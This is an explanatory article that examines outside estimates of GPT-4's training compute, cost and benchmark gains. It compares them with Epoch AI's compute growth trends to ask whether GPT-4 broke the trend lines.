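# Did GPT-4 break the trend lines? Outside estimates of its training compute and benchmark gains

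## What GPT-4 was compared with, and what counts as breaking a trend

GPT-4 is a large language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it on 14 March 2023. Researchers had known for some years that such models improve fairly regularly with more training computation, and that developers were using several times more of it each year. They plot both trends as lines on a chart and extend the lines to estimate how well the next model will perform and how much computation its training will take. GPT-4's test scores were so far above those of earlier models that people asked whether it had broken the trends. The answer depends on which trend they mean and on how much computation GPT-4's training took, which OpenAI did not publish.

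### What OpenAI published and what it withheld

Most of the public facts about GPT-4 come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4 is a Transformer, the network design nearly all large language models share. OpenAI first trained it to predict text, using public data, such as web pages, and data licensed from other companies. It then adjusted the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of human test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom tenth. GPT-4 also beat every earlier language model on all seven standard tests OpenAI listed.

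In a safety document attached to the report, OpenAI dated the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022, seven months before the release. Training compute at the frontier has grown about four to five times a year, so a trend line is more than twice as high in March 2023 as in August 2022. GPT-4 therefore looks less exceptional when plotted at its release date than at the end of its training.

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Jakub Pachocki, then a member of OpenAI's technical staff, thought the model was more accurate partly because it was larger and had more training data, according to Fortune (2023), but he gave no figures. In May 2024, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, an entry in an index of how much AI developers disclose, still cited the company's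 refusal as the reason for recording no information. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, December 2025) still relied on estimates of GPT-4's compute and training time.

OpenAI did publish one kind of trend line, which it fitted to much smaller models trained by the same methods. The formula was L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute, L is the loss (how badly the model predicts text), a and b are constants that set the shape of the curve, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The small models used up to ten thousand times less compute than GPT-4, and the extended curve came close to GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI also forecast pass rates on groups of programming problems, using models trained with about a thousand times less compute. Those forecasts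 held up well, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI's charts of both forecasts show training compute only relative to GPT-4's, which is set to 1, so outsiders cannot read the actual amount from them.

GPT-4 was therefore on the one set of trend lines that only insiders could draw. But those lines describe models that OpenAI built in one particular way. A better way of building models could have its own predictable curve above everyone else's, so GPT-4 could have been on OpenAI's trend and still have broken the trend set by other developers.

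### The yardsticks and the earlier models

Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and 2e25 FLOP means a 2 followed by 25 zeros. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, counts only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring. The one that matters most for GPT-4 is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Students collected its nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions from practice exams and other free sources. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. People without special training, hired online, scored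 34.5%. The researchers estimated that experts would score 89.8%, based partly on educated guesses.

Researchers usually test language models on MMLU with few-shot prompting, the technique at the centre of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which presented GPT-3. The tester puts a few solved questions (five, for the scores below) before the real one, ends the text with "Answer:", and takes whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability. This involves no further training. The other test in the table, HumanEval, is a set of 164 short Python programming problems. The model writes a function for each, and the tester runs the code to see whether it works.

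| Model | Developer and year | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | about 3.1e23 | 43.9% | not in OpenAI's comparison |
| PaLM 540B | Google, 2022 | about 2.5e24 | 69.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI, 2022 | never disclosed | 70.0% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | about 2.1e25 (outside estimate) | 86.4% | 67.0% |

The compute figures for GPT-3 and PaLM are more solid than the one for GPT-4. Anyone can reproduce the first two with a standard approximation of six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15e23 operations. PaLM has 540 billion parameters and Google used about 780 billion tokens, which gives 2.5e24. Neither number is public for GPT-4. Epoch AI puts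 its compute at "likely around 2e25 FLOP", and the more exact-looking 2.1e25 is an inference from indirect evidence.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured GPT-3's MMLU score, Google measured PaLM's, and OpenAI measured those of its own two later models. The best outside few-shot score that OpenAI listed was 70.7%, from U-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained a little further. Flan-PaLM, which Google had also tuned to follow instructions, reached 75.2%. GPT-4 leads PaLM by 17 points, U-PaLM by just under 16 and Flan-PaLM by 11.

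### Three claims that people run together

Within days of the release, people were arguing, by different standards, about whether GPT-4 was ahead of schedule or behind it. Robert_AIZI (2023), in *GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded that progress was "continuing without slowing". A commenter called hold_my_fish disagreed, pointing out that GPT-3 came one year after GPT-2, but GPT-4 came three years after GPT-3. If the two steps were about the same size, progress had slowed to a third of its earlier speed. The commenter granted that someone who cared mainly about the bar exam would see an acceleration. Robert_AIZI then dropped the wording about speed and suggested "continuing without hitting a wall" instead. The essayist Gwern thought GPT-4 looked like the obvious follow-up that one might have predicted in May 2020, not like three years of advances by researchers of that quality.

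Some of this is a real disagreement about GPT-4. A good deal of it, though, comes from putting claims that need different evidence under one word:

- GPT-4's training compute was above the trend for its date. Checking this takes an estimate of its compute and a history of what other frontier models used. Test scores have no bearing on it.
- GPT-4's scores were above what its compute predicts. Checking this takes the scores, the compute estimate, and a curve fitted to earlier models. The estimate has to come from something other than the scores, or the argument goes in a circle. If the estimate is too low, the model looks better for its size than it really was.
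- GPT-4's scores were above their trend over time. Scores and dates are enough to check this, which makes it the easiest of the claims to test and the least informative about causes.

An invented example shows how these come apart. Suppose that frontier compute grows tenfold every year, and that a test score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Last year's best model used 1 unit of compute and scored 40. For this year the lines predict 10 units and a score of 50. Now imagine three models that might appear instead:

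| Model | Compute | Score | Compute against its trend | Score against what its compute predicts | Score against its trend over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 units | 60 | ten times too high | as predicted | 10 points above |
| B | 10 units | 60 | on the line | 10 points above | 10 points above |
| C | 100 units | 50 | ten times too high | 10 points below | on the line |

Models A and B look the same if you have only their scores and release dates, but A's developer spent more, while B's developer got more out of its models without increasing its budget. Model C's score is low for its size but ordinary for its release date.

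In this toy world the differences add up exactly. Write s for a model's score, C for its compute and C* for the compute that the trend gives for its date. Then:

(s − score predicted from the date) = (s − score predicted from C) + 10 × log₁₀(C / C*)

For model C the right-hand side is −10 + 10, which is zero. In real trends, the two terms on the right don't account for everything, because training methods also improved over the years, and part of the historical rise in scores came from those improvements rather than from extra compute.

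Whether returns to compute appear to be shrinking also depends on how gains are scaled, even when everyone accepts the same measurements. In the table of real models, compute rises about eightfold from GPT-3 to PaLM, and MMLU rises by 25.4 points. Compute rises about eightfold again from PaLM to GPT-4, if the outside estimate is right, but MMLU rises by only 17.1 points, which suggests shrinking returns. Counting errors suggests the opposite, because the move from GPT-3 to PaLM removed 45% of the wrong answers and the move from PaLM to GPT-4 removed 56%. Progress over time was faster in the move to GPT-4 by either measure, since PaLM came out nearly two years after GPT-3 and only eleven months before GPT-4. These figures are simple arithmetic on the table, and two intervals are far too few to establish a trend.

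MMLU scores also don't follow a straight line that can be extended. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters all scored within about a percentage point of the 25% expected from guessing, and only the version with 175 billion scored clearly higher. Because scores stay near 25% for a long stretch, then climb, and must level off somewhere below 100%, anyone predicting them has to choose the shape of a curve.

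### Why GPT-3.5 is a weak reference point

OpenAI compared GPT-4 mainly with GPT-3.5, and the move from the bottom tenth to the top tenth on the bar exam is between those two models. This is a poor comparison for judging trends, though it is the natural one for a customer deciding whether to upgrade.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows GPT-3.5's training compute, so it can't be plotted on a chart of scores against compute. OpenAI wrote on its GPT-4 release page that it had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a first "test run" of a rebuilt training system, and that it found and fixed some bugs as a result. The gap between the two models may therefore reflect faults in the test run as much as GPT-4's strengths, though OpenAI did not say how much difference the bugs made.

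It is also unclear which model the name "GPT-3.5" refers to. OpenAI's index of its models, which survives in copies such as *GPT-3.5*, describes a series "trained on a blend of text and code from before Q4 2021". The series included a base model for completing code, two successive models that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions, and later a version for chat. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) studies the second instruction-following model, text-davinci-003, and describes it as "often-referred to as GPT-3.5". The column heading in OpenAI's table of benchmark scores is just "GPT-3.5".

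The amount of code in a model's training data probably affects its scores. GPT-3.5 and PaLM score about the same on MMLU (70.0% and 69.3%), but GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of the HumanEval problems and PaLM 26.2%. GPT-4's programming gain is 19 points over GPT-3.5 and 41 over PaLM. Because models with similar general knowledge scores can differ this much in programming, a programming score is weak evidence of general progress unless one knows how much code each model was trained on.

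Tuning is harder to judge. It can change a score. Hendrycks and colleagues found, for example, that UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model tuned on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9% on MMLU, beating a version of GPT-3 sixteen times its size. But OpenAI's evidence suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a different kind of tuning, does little for exam results. GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice exam questions OpenAI tried, and OpenAI added that RLHF lowers exam performance unless developers actively work to prevent it. If GPT-3.5 behaved the same way, RLHF did not inflate its scores and may have lowered them slightly, though this is an inference from one model to another. OpenAI also used the untuned GPT-4 for the benchmarks in the table, so the 16-point gap on MMLU may be between an untuned model and a tuned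 one.

GPT-3.5's scores can still be plotted by date if we know which version was tested. But testing whether GPT-4 did better than expected from its compute requires starting from models whose compute is on record, such as GPT-3 and PaLM.

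## How outsiders estimated GPT-4's training compute

People outside OpenAI have estimated GPT-4's training compute from the hardware used to train it, and from the size of the model and its training text. For other models whose developers kept such details secret, they have also estimated compute from benchmark scores. The GPT-4 estimates depend on leaks and press reports, and most fall between 2e25 and 3e25 FLOP.

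### Chips, speed and time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × training time

The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's documentation. Utilisation, the share of that speed that a real training run achieves, is well under 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the organisation fills gaps in its database, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs.

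Peak speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's A100, which OpenAI very probably used for GPT-4, can do 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers but only 19.5 trillion with 32-bit ones. Developers mostly train large language models with 16-bit numbers, so 312 trillion is the figure to use. Using the 32-bit figure would throw the estimate off by a factor of 16.

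Outsiders can estimate training compute with few assumptions if the developer publishes its chip-time. OpenAI reported that training one of its image models took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimated 8.1e21 FLOP from this, assuming only the number format and a utilisation of 30%. For GPT-4, OpenAI published neither the number of chips nor the training time.

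The most detailed account of both came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, on 10 July 2023. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote that they had gathered their information from many sources. Only paying subscribers can read the detailed figures, and most other people know them from summaries that circulated soon afterwards. According to those summaries, OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, at 32% to 36% utilisation. The calculation then goes like this:

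- 25,000 chips at 312e12 operations a second make 7.8e18 operations a second at full speed.
- At full speed they would do 6.1e25 operations in 90 days and 6.7e25 in 100 days.
- 32% of the smaller number is 1.9e25, and 36% of the larger is 2.4e25.

These products are simple arithmetic on the leaked inputs. The total that circulated with them, 2.15e25, is near the middle of the range.

### Parameters and training text

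Epoch prefers to count operations directly when it can, because this doesn't require guessing utilisation. It approximates the count as six operations per parameter per token, the same approximation that gives the compute of GPT-3 and PaLM. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition done with each parameter when the model makes a prediction. The other four come from working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction.

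GPT-3 and PaLM are dense models, meaning that every parameter is used to process every token. GPT-4 is apparently a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts take up memory but do no arithmetic for that token, so the formula should include only the active parameters, meaning those that a token passes through.

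The leaked figures are 280 billion active parameters, out of about 1.8 trillion in total, and 13 trillion tokens:

6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion = 2.2e25 FLOP

Using all 1.8 trillion parameters would give 1.4e26, more than six times as much. The 13 trillion tokens reportedly include repeats, with fewer than 7.5 trillion distinct tokens. Repeats count toward training compute because the chips redo the arithmetic each time they process the same text. Counting each distinct token only once would give an estimate that is too low, less than 1.3e25.

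Readers can partly check Patel and Wong's argument that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts. To produce a token, a dense model has to read all its parameters from memory. They calculated that even a server with eight H100s, the generation after the A100, couldn't do this fast enough for a dense model with a trillion parameters to write 33 tokens a second, the speed a very fast reader would need. The practical limit was around 300 billion parameters. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed, on A100s, for $0.06 per thousand tokens.

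The argument works only if GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters, and readers have to trust their sources for that. A dense model of 200 billion parameters might also have matched the speed and price. It would need about 18 trillion training tokens to reach 2.2e25 FLOP, so the architecture alone doesn't determine the compute.

### Working backwards from test scores

If neither the hardware nor the model's size is known, the test scores may still be. Benchmark imputation means inferring a model's compute from its scores. Epoch AI used it for several models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, in these steps:

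1. Collect benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known, and for the models in question.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that gives the score expected from a given amount of compute.
3. Read each curve backwards, from the unknown model's score to the compute that would produce it.
4. Take the median of the answers from the different benchmarks.

Estimating a model's training compute from its benchmark score is risky where the curve relating the two flattens out. Suppose that scores on a four-choice test climb from 25% towards 100%, passing 62.5% at 1e24 FLOP, 85% at 1e25 and about 96% at 1e26. Two extra points then correspond to about 20% more compute near the middle of the curve, but to almost three times as much compute near 96%. A lucky guess or a few faulty questions can easily change a score by two points, so it helps to use many benchmarks and take the median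 estimate.

Epoch checked the method by leaving out one model of known compute at a time and predicting its compute from the rest. The prediction was within about 15% of the true value for Qwen-2, about a third too low for the largest Llama 3 model, and 4.6 times too high for DeepSeek-V2. On average, the predictions were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

Epoch didn't use this method for GPT-4. Comparing a model's scores with compute inferred from those scores would be circular, and Epoch advises leaving imputed values out of studies of how scores relate to compute.

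Even without the circularity, the curves would probably underestimate GPT-4's training compute. Developers learn over time to get the same scores from less compute, and Epoch deliberately fitted its curves to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family of 2024. GPT-4 was trained two years earlier and may have needed more compute than those models to reach a given score.

### The other figures in circulation

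Outsiders had much less information before the release. A forecast from early 2023 assumed that OpenAI had between 2,000 and 15,000 A100s, that training took one to six months, and that each chip achieved 160 trillion operations a second, about half its peak. The median result was 5.6e24 FLOP, with the middle half of the results between 3.2e24 and 9.7e24.

Epoch's later figure of 2.1e25 FLOP is nearly four times the forecast's median. The forecast assumed higher utilization of each chip than the leaked 32% to 36%, but if the leak is right, it underestimated the number of chips. One reader said at the time that the total might well be above 15,000, since Microsoft had announced a machine with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI in May 2020 and OpenAI had expanded it since.

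The figure of 3e25 has a different origin. In *A Really Big Computer*, an August 2023 blog post, the programmer George Hotz (geohot) wrote that GPT-4 took 25,000 A100s about 90 days, for a total of 3e25 FLOP. He gave neither a source nor a utilisation, but his total implies a utilisation of about 49%. That is at the top of Epoch's typical range and well above what the leak reported for the same chips and time. Someone discussing the GPT-4 release on LessWrong had already got roughly 3e25 by assuming 50%. The gap between 2e25 and 3e25 therefore comes mostly from different utilisation figures, not different estimates of the machine's size.

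Another figure comes from a competitor, the start-up Inflection AI. In *Inflection-2.5*, its March 2024 announcement of a new model, the company said that the model approached GPT-4's performance with "only 40% of the amount of compute for training". Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the claim on his blog and remarked that he hadn't known GPT-4's compute was public knowledge.

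Forty percent of Epoch's 2.1e25 FLOP is 8.4e24. But Inflection AI's previous model had already used about 1e25 FLOP on 5,000 H100s, according to its announcement, *Inflection-2*. Epoch thought it unlikely that the better, newer model had used less, so it also entered 1e25 for Inflection-2.5 instead of using the 40% figure.

If Inflection-2.5 used at least 1e25 FLOP and this was 40% of GPT-4's compute, then GPT-4 used at least 2.5e25 FLOP. But "about 1e25" may be a rounded number, and Inflection didn't explain how it knew the compute of a rival's model. The company may have calculated the percentage from an estimate already in circulation, in which case it isn't independent evidence of GPT-4's compute.

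### Nvidia's remarks in 2024

The closest thing to a public confirmation came from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at the company's conference in March 2024. According to Chiang's unofficial transcript in *Think in Context*, Huang said the latest OpenAI model had approximately 1.8 trillion parameters and took "30 40 50 billion quadrillion" operations to train, which is 3e25 to 5e25. He later said that training a GPT model of this size had "apparently" taken three to five months with 25,000 "amp", presumably Ampere, the chip generation that includes the A100.

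Huang didn't name GPT-4 in these passages. Reporters made that connection, for example in AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2024). ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* also gives the figure of 30 billion quadrillion operations, but doesn't link it to a particular model. NVIDIA's developer blog has used a model labelled "GPT-MoE-1.8T" (MoE stands for mixture of experts) to show off new chips, but doesn't identify that model as GPT-4 either.

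Huang's statement is weaker support than it seems, even though Nvidia made the chips and may well have known how OpenAI used them. The figures of 1.8 trillion parameters and 25,000 chips had already been circulating for eight months, and he said "apparently", which is an odd word for someone with inside knowledge. He introduced his calculation as "CEO math", and it is hard to tell what he multiplied. Six operations per parameter per token, with 1.8 trillion parameters and 2.8 trillion tokens, gives 3e25 operations, but this treats the model as dense. With 280 billion active parameters, reaching the same total would take about 18 trillion tokens.

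Huang also said that 8,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips could do the job in 90 days. At 16-bit precision, 8,000 H100s have almost the same combined peak speed as 25,000 A100s, so this may just be a conversion of the A100 figure. Huang's only new information was the longer training time. At 34% utilisation, 25,000 A100s would do 2.1e25 operations in three months and 3.4e25 in five.

| Estimate | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | What it uses |
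|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release forecast | early 2023 | 5.6e24 | guesses about chips and time |
| Epoch AI | about 2e25 by May 2023, 2.1e25 since | 2.1e25 | hardware and training time |
| SemiAnalysis, as summarised | July 2023 | 2.15e25 | leaked details |
| geohot | August 2023 | 3e25 | 25,000 A100s for about 90 days |
| Huang, if he meant GPT-4 | March 2024 | 3e25 to 5e25 | parameters and tokens |
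| Inflection AI, turned around | March 2024 | at least 2.5e25 | the 40% claim and a floor of 1e25 |

### How much of the agreement comes from one leak

With SemiAnalysis's figures, the hardware method and the parameter count both give about 2.2e25. This agreement is weak confirmation because both sets of inputs came from the same report and, judging by the numbers, may be even more closely connected.

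Dividing the 2.2e25 FLOP estimated from the parameter count by what 25,000 A100s could do at full speed gives a utilisation of 36% for 90 days and 32% for 100 days. These are exactly the two ends of the leaked utilisation range. Outsiders can't be sure how SemiAnalysis arrived at that range, but most likely someone calculated it from the parameters and tokens, which is a normal way to work out utilisation. If so, the hardware method just reproduces the estimate from the parameter count. Its range of 1.9e25 to 2.4e25 would also be an artefact, because the shorter time goes with the higher utilisation, so their product hardly changes.

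The agreement still shows that the leaked figures are consistent with each other. Invented values for chips, time, parameters and tokens could easily have implied a utilisation of 5% or 150%. The leaked values imply a utilisation at the lower end of what Epoch considers typical, which is believable for such a large cluster, although someone who invented the figures carefully could have produced the same result.

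The order of events provides better support. Epoch's estimate of about 2e25 FLOP was already in use by May 2023, before SemiAnalysis published its report. Epoch also assumed a different number of chips from the one SemiAnalysis later gave, so it can't have copied the leak, yet the two estimates were nearly the same.

The estimates may not have been fully independent. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had already described GPT-4's architecture in broad terms in January 2023, and Epoch AI says that its estimate uses "secondhand reporting" about the hardware and the duration. Rumours about the number of chips also circulated early. In the first months of 2023, people discussing GPT-4 cited a note in which the bank Morgan Stanley said that OpenAI was training its next model on 25,000 GPUs, and implied that most of these had also been used for GPT-4. The figure for the next model may have been mistakenly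 applied to GPT-4. If OpenAI used, say, 17,500 chips for GPT-4, halfway between the 10,000 of 2020 and the 25,000 in the note, the hardware estimate would drop by 30%.

Nothing better seems to have replaced these sources. In December 2025 Lee still gave GPT-4's training time as 90 to 100 days, the SemiAnalysis range. So even though Epoch's early estimate was independent, we can't assume every number in its database today is.

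### Why the cost figures disagree

Published figures for GPT-4's cost range from $40 million to $800 million, mostly because they count different things. Estimators generally start from chips and hours, so the cost figures are not much use for checking the compute estimates.

The lowest and highest figures come from the same paper. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, including servers and networking. But a company still owns its hardware after a training run and can use it for something else. They therefore also estimated the cost of the final run alone, counting only electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run, and got $40 million.

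The paper's method can be followed using the leaked count of 25,000 chips. Dividing $800 million by that count gives $32,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and cables. The paper assumes that hardware loses about 28% of its value every year. The A100 came out in 2020, so that $32,000 of hardware would have been worth about $17,000 when training started in 2022. Over the next 95 days it would lose roughly 8% of that, or $1,400. The loss for all 25,000 chips is $35 million, and electricity brings the total closer to the paper's $40 million.

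The $63 million in the SemiAnalysis summaries is a rental price. It works out to slightly over $1 per chip-hour, since 25,000 chips running for 90 to 100 days make 54 to 60 million chip-hours. OpenAI could expect a rate that low only with a long commitment. At $3 an hour, the A100 rate used in the pre-release forecast, the same chip-hours would cost $160 million to $180 million. Cottier and colleagues found that costs calculated from cloud rental prices were about twice their own estimates on average. They consider the rental-based figures too high for frontier developers, who mostly own their hardware or have private rental deals.

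*Report on Frontier Model Training*, published on LessWrong in 2023, estimates that GPT-4 cost half a billion dollars, including the hardware and the company's running costs during development. Part of the evidence was a leak that OpenAI had spent over $400 million on computing and data in 2022. As a cross-check, 25,000 A100s at $15,000 each cost $375 million, and if chips are 70% of the price of a cluster, the whole cluster costs about $535 million. Cottier and colleagues get $800 million, largely because they add more for servers and networking, which roughly doubles the price of an A100.

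| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $40 million | value the hardware lost during the final training run, plus electricity |
| $63 million | rent for the same hardware during the final run |
| $90 million | value the hardware lost over the whole development, including experiments |
| about $500 million | buying the hardware and running the company while it makes the model |
| $800 million | buying the hardware, with servers and networking |

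One reader of the half-billion estimate objected that it assigns the full price of the equipment to a single model, though the equipment has a longer life. If OpenAI bought the chips for $375 million and used them for six months of tests, three of training and nine of serving customers, only half of the price, about $188 million, would belong to making the model. The reply was that the estimate is meant to show how much capital a company needs before it can start, and that nobody could say what a used A100 would sell for. Both points are reasonable. The half billion is a measure of the barrier to entry, while $40 million is closer to the economic cost of the final run. Cottier and colleagues, who produced the $40 million figure, also gave a figure of $90 million that includes experiments and failed attempts. For that figure, they assumed that total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final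 run.

### How uncertain the estimate is

Epoch labels its estimate of 2.1e25 "low-precision". Its guide uses GPT-4 as an example of a less certain category, "speculative", which has a 90% interval of a factor of 31 in each direction. For GPT-4's compute, that interval would run from 7e23 to 6.5e26, with the lower end well below PaLM's compute. However, the label is a poor guide to GPT-4's compute because it is a broad category and applies to whichever of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size Epoch knows least about. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* attributes to Epoch's researchers a later, narrower range of 1e25 to 1e26.

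Under the hardware formula, 25,000 A100s could reach the upper end of this range, 1e26 operations, in five months only by running at their full theoretical speed the whole time, which doesn't happen. OpenAI would have needed many more chips or much more time, but it had only about five months if one machine trained GPT-3.5 around March 2022 and then GPT-4 by August. The lower end, 1e25 operations, is easier to reach. About 12,000 A100s could do it in 90 days at 34% utilisation, and that is not many more GPUs than Microsoft had announced in 2020.

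Varying the inputs within what the evidence allows gives a more useful range. The result is 1.3e25 with 17,500 chips, 90 days and 30% utilisation, and 5e25 with 25,000 chips, 150 days and 50% utilisation. This is again simple arithmetic, not a statistical interval, and the ends are unlikely because every input would have to be off in the same direction. The range suggests that 2.1e25 is probably right to within a factor of about two, though the true figure could be somewhat further above it than below. Even the low end is five times PaLM's compute, and the high end is twenty times.

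## Where the estimate falls on Epoch AI's compute trend

GPT-4's estimated 2.1e25 FLOP is about eight times the compute of PaLM, which came out eleven months earlier. Between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4, frontier training compute grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year, and Epoch AI puts the general trend at 4 to 5. By that comparison, GPT-4 was on the trend line. Other reasonable comparisons put it two to three times above the line, but the estimate itself could be off by about that much.

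### How Epoch draws the line

The trend comes from *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, which Epoch AI published in 2024 with data up to May of that year. Epoch had compute estimates for 333 notable models since 2010, up from 98 in its first analysis two years earlier. It counted a model as notable if its paper had more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a recognised benchmark, many people used it, or it mattered historically. The fits follow Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* and normally leave out the smaller members of a model family, so that a single design isn't counted several times.

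Many notable models were small even for their time, so Epoch's frontier includes only models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

In each group it fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

log₁₀ C = α + βt

Here C is training compute, t is the release date in years, and α and β are constants that set the height and slope of the line. Compute grows by a factor of 10^β a year, so a slope of 0.61 means it grows 4.1 times a year, or doubles about every six months. To see how much the slope depends on which models are in the data, Epoch drew 1,000 random samples from its list, allowing repeats, and fitted a line to each. The intervals below come from the spread of those slopes.

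| Models | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Frontier models | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
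| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| OpenAI's top models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |

Epoch labels most of these as 90% intervals, but elsewhere in the same article it labels a few of them as 80%, so they are best read as approximate. The intervals also don't account for mistakes that push many compute estimates in the same direction.

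The 9.5x figure for language models is the outlier. Epoch attributes this to language models starting far below the largest systems of the time, such as game-playing programs, and catching up with them around 2020. After that, they could grow only as fast as the frontier. Epoch therefore recommends 4x to 5x a year as a summary of recent growth, but allows that the top language models may have grown by as much as 7x.

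The frontier growth rate doesn't depend much on defining the frontier as the top ten models. Epoch got between 5.2x and 5.4x per year since 2010 for every cut-off from the top five to the top twenty. A later Epoch fit for frontier models since 2018 again gave 4.2x per year, and the result changed little when Epoch used the top five or fifteen models, or started in 2017 or 2019.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

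A line fitted to the ten largest models passes through the middle of them, so the single largest model will usually be above it. Comparing GPT-4 with that line would make almost any record-holder look exceptional. Epoch avoided this by starting from an earlier record-holder, GPT-3, and applying only the growth rate:

expected compute = compute of the starting model × (yearly growth)^(years elapsed)

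GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP and came out in late May 2020, 2.8 years before GPT-4. Growth of 4x a year multiplies compute by about 48 over that time, and growth of 5x by about 90. Epoch rounds the resulting projections for GPT-4 to 1e25 and 3e25 FLOP, and its estimate of 2e25 lies between them.

This predicts something that has already happened, and it is partly circular because GPT-4 is in the data behind the growth rates. GPT-4 hardly affects the rate for notable models, since it is one of 333. It affects the recent frontier rates more, because they are based on fewer models and GPT-4 is one of the largest. Epoch also knew the GPT-4 estimate when it chose 4x to 5x as the best summary.

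As a check, Epoch repeated the fits using only models released before GPT-3. Training compute had then been growing by 3.2x a year (2.7x to 3.8x) for notable models and 6.9x (5.9x to 8.0x) for frontier models. A simple extrapolation from GPT-3 at these rates gives about 8e24 and 7e25 FLOP by March 2023. The GPT-4 estimate is 2.6 times the lower figure and less than a third of the higher one. Epoch considers GPT-4's compute reasonably consistent with these trends, and it is, but the range spans almost a factor of nine, so any model with between three and 27 times PaLM's compute would also have fitted.

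The growth rates that Epoch found in February 2022 are a harder test, because GPT-3 was in the data but GPT-4 was more than a year from release. Training compute for all notable models since 2010 had grown 4.4x a year, which gives 1.9e25 FLOP by March 2023, almost exactly the estimate for GPT-4. But the same paper found that compute for large-scale models grew only 2.3x a year between 2016 and 2022. That rate gives 3.2e24 FLOP, and the estimate for GPT-4 is more than six times that.

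Anyone who had relied on the slower rate, which was the one for the largest models, would have called GPT-4 a clear break. Epoch later changed how it defines the largest models. The old rule selected models well above the average for their period (0.76 standard deviations, on a logarithmic scale), and Epoch thinks the new top-ten rule is less sensitive to outliers and small models. Even with the old rule, Epoch's 2024 data gave growth of 3.7x a year since 2010. The slower rate therefore looks like a poor description of the trend, but it took more data to show that, so some of the confidence that GPT-4 was on schedule is hindsight.

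### Starting from PaLM, or from the end of training

Two choices in the retrodiction favour the conclusion that GPT-4 was on trend. Epoch started from GPT-3, though PaLM was a more recent record-holder, and it dated GPT-4 to its release, though OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022. The table shows how changing these choices affects the result, using simple arithmetic and an estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4.

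| Starting model | Date used for GPT-4 | Growth per year | Expected compute (FLOP) | GPT-4 relative to the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | release, March 2023 | 4x to 5x | 1.5e25 to 2.8e25 | 0.8 to 1.4 times |
| GPT-3 | release, March 2023 | 3.2x to 6.9x | 8e24 to 7e25 | 0.3 to 2.6 times |
| PaLM | release, March 2023 | 4x to 5x | 9e24 to 1.1e25 | about twice |
| GPT-3 | end of training, August 2022 | 4x to 5x | 7e24 to 1.1e25 | 2 to 3 times |
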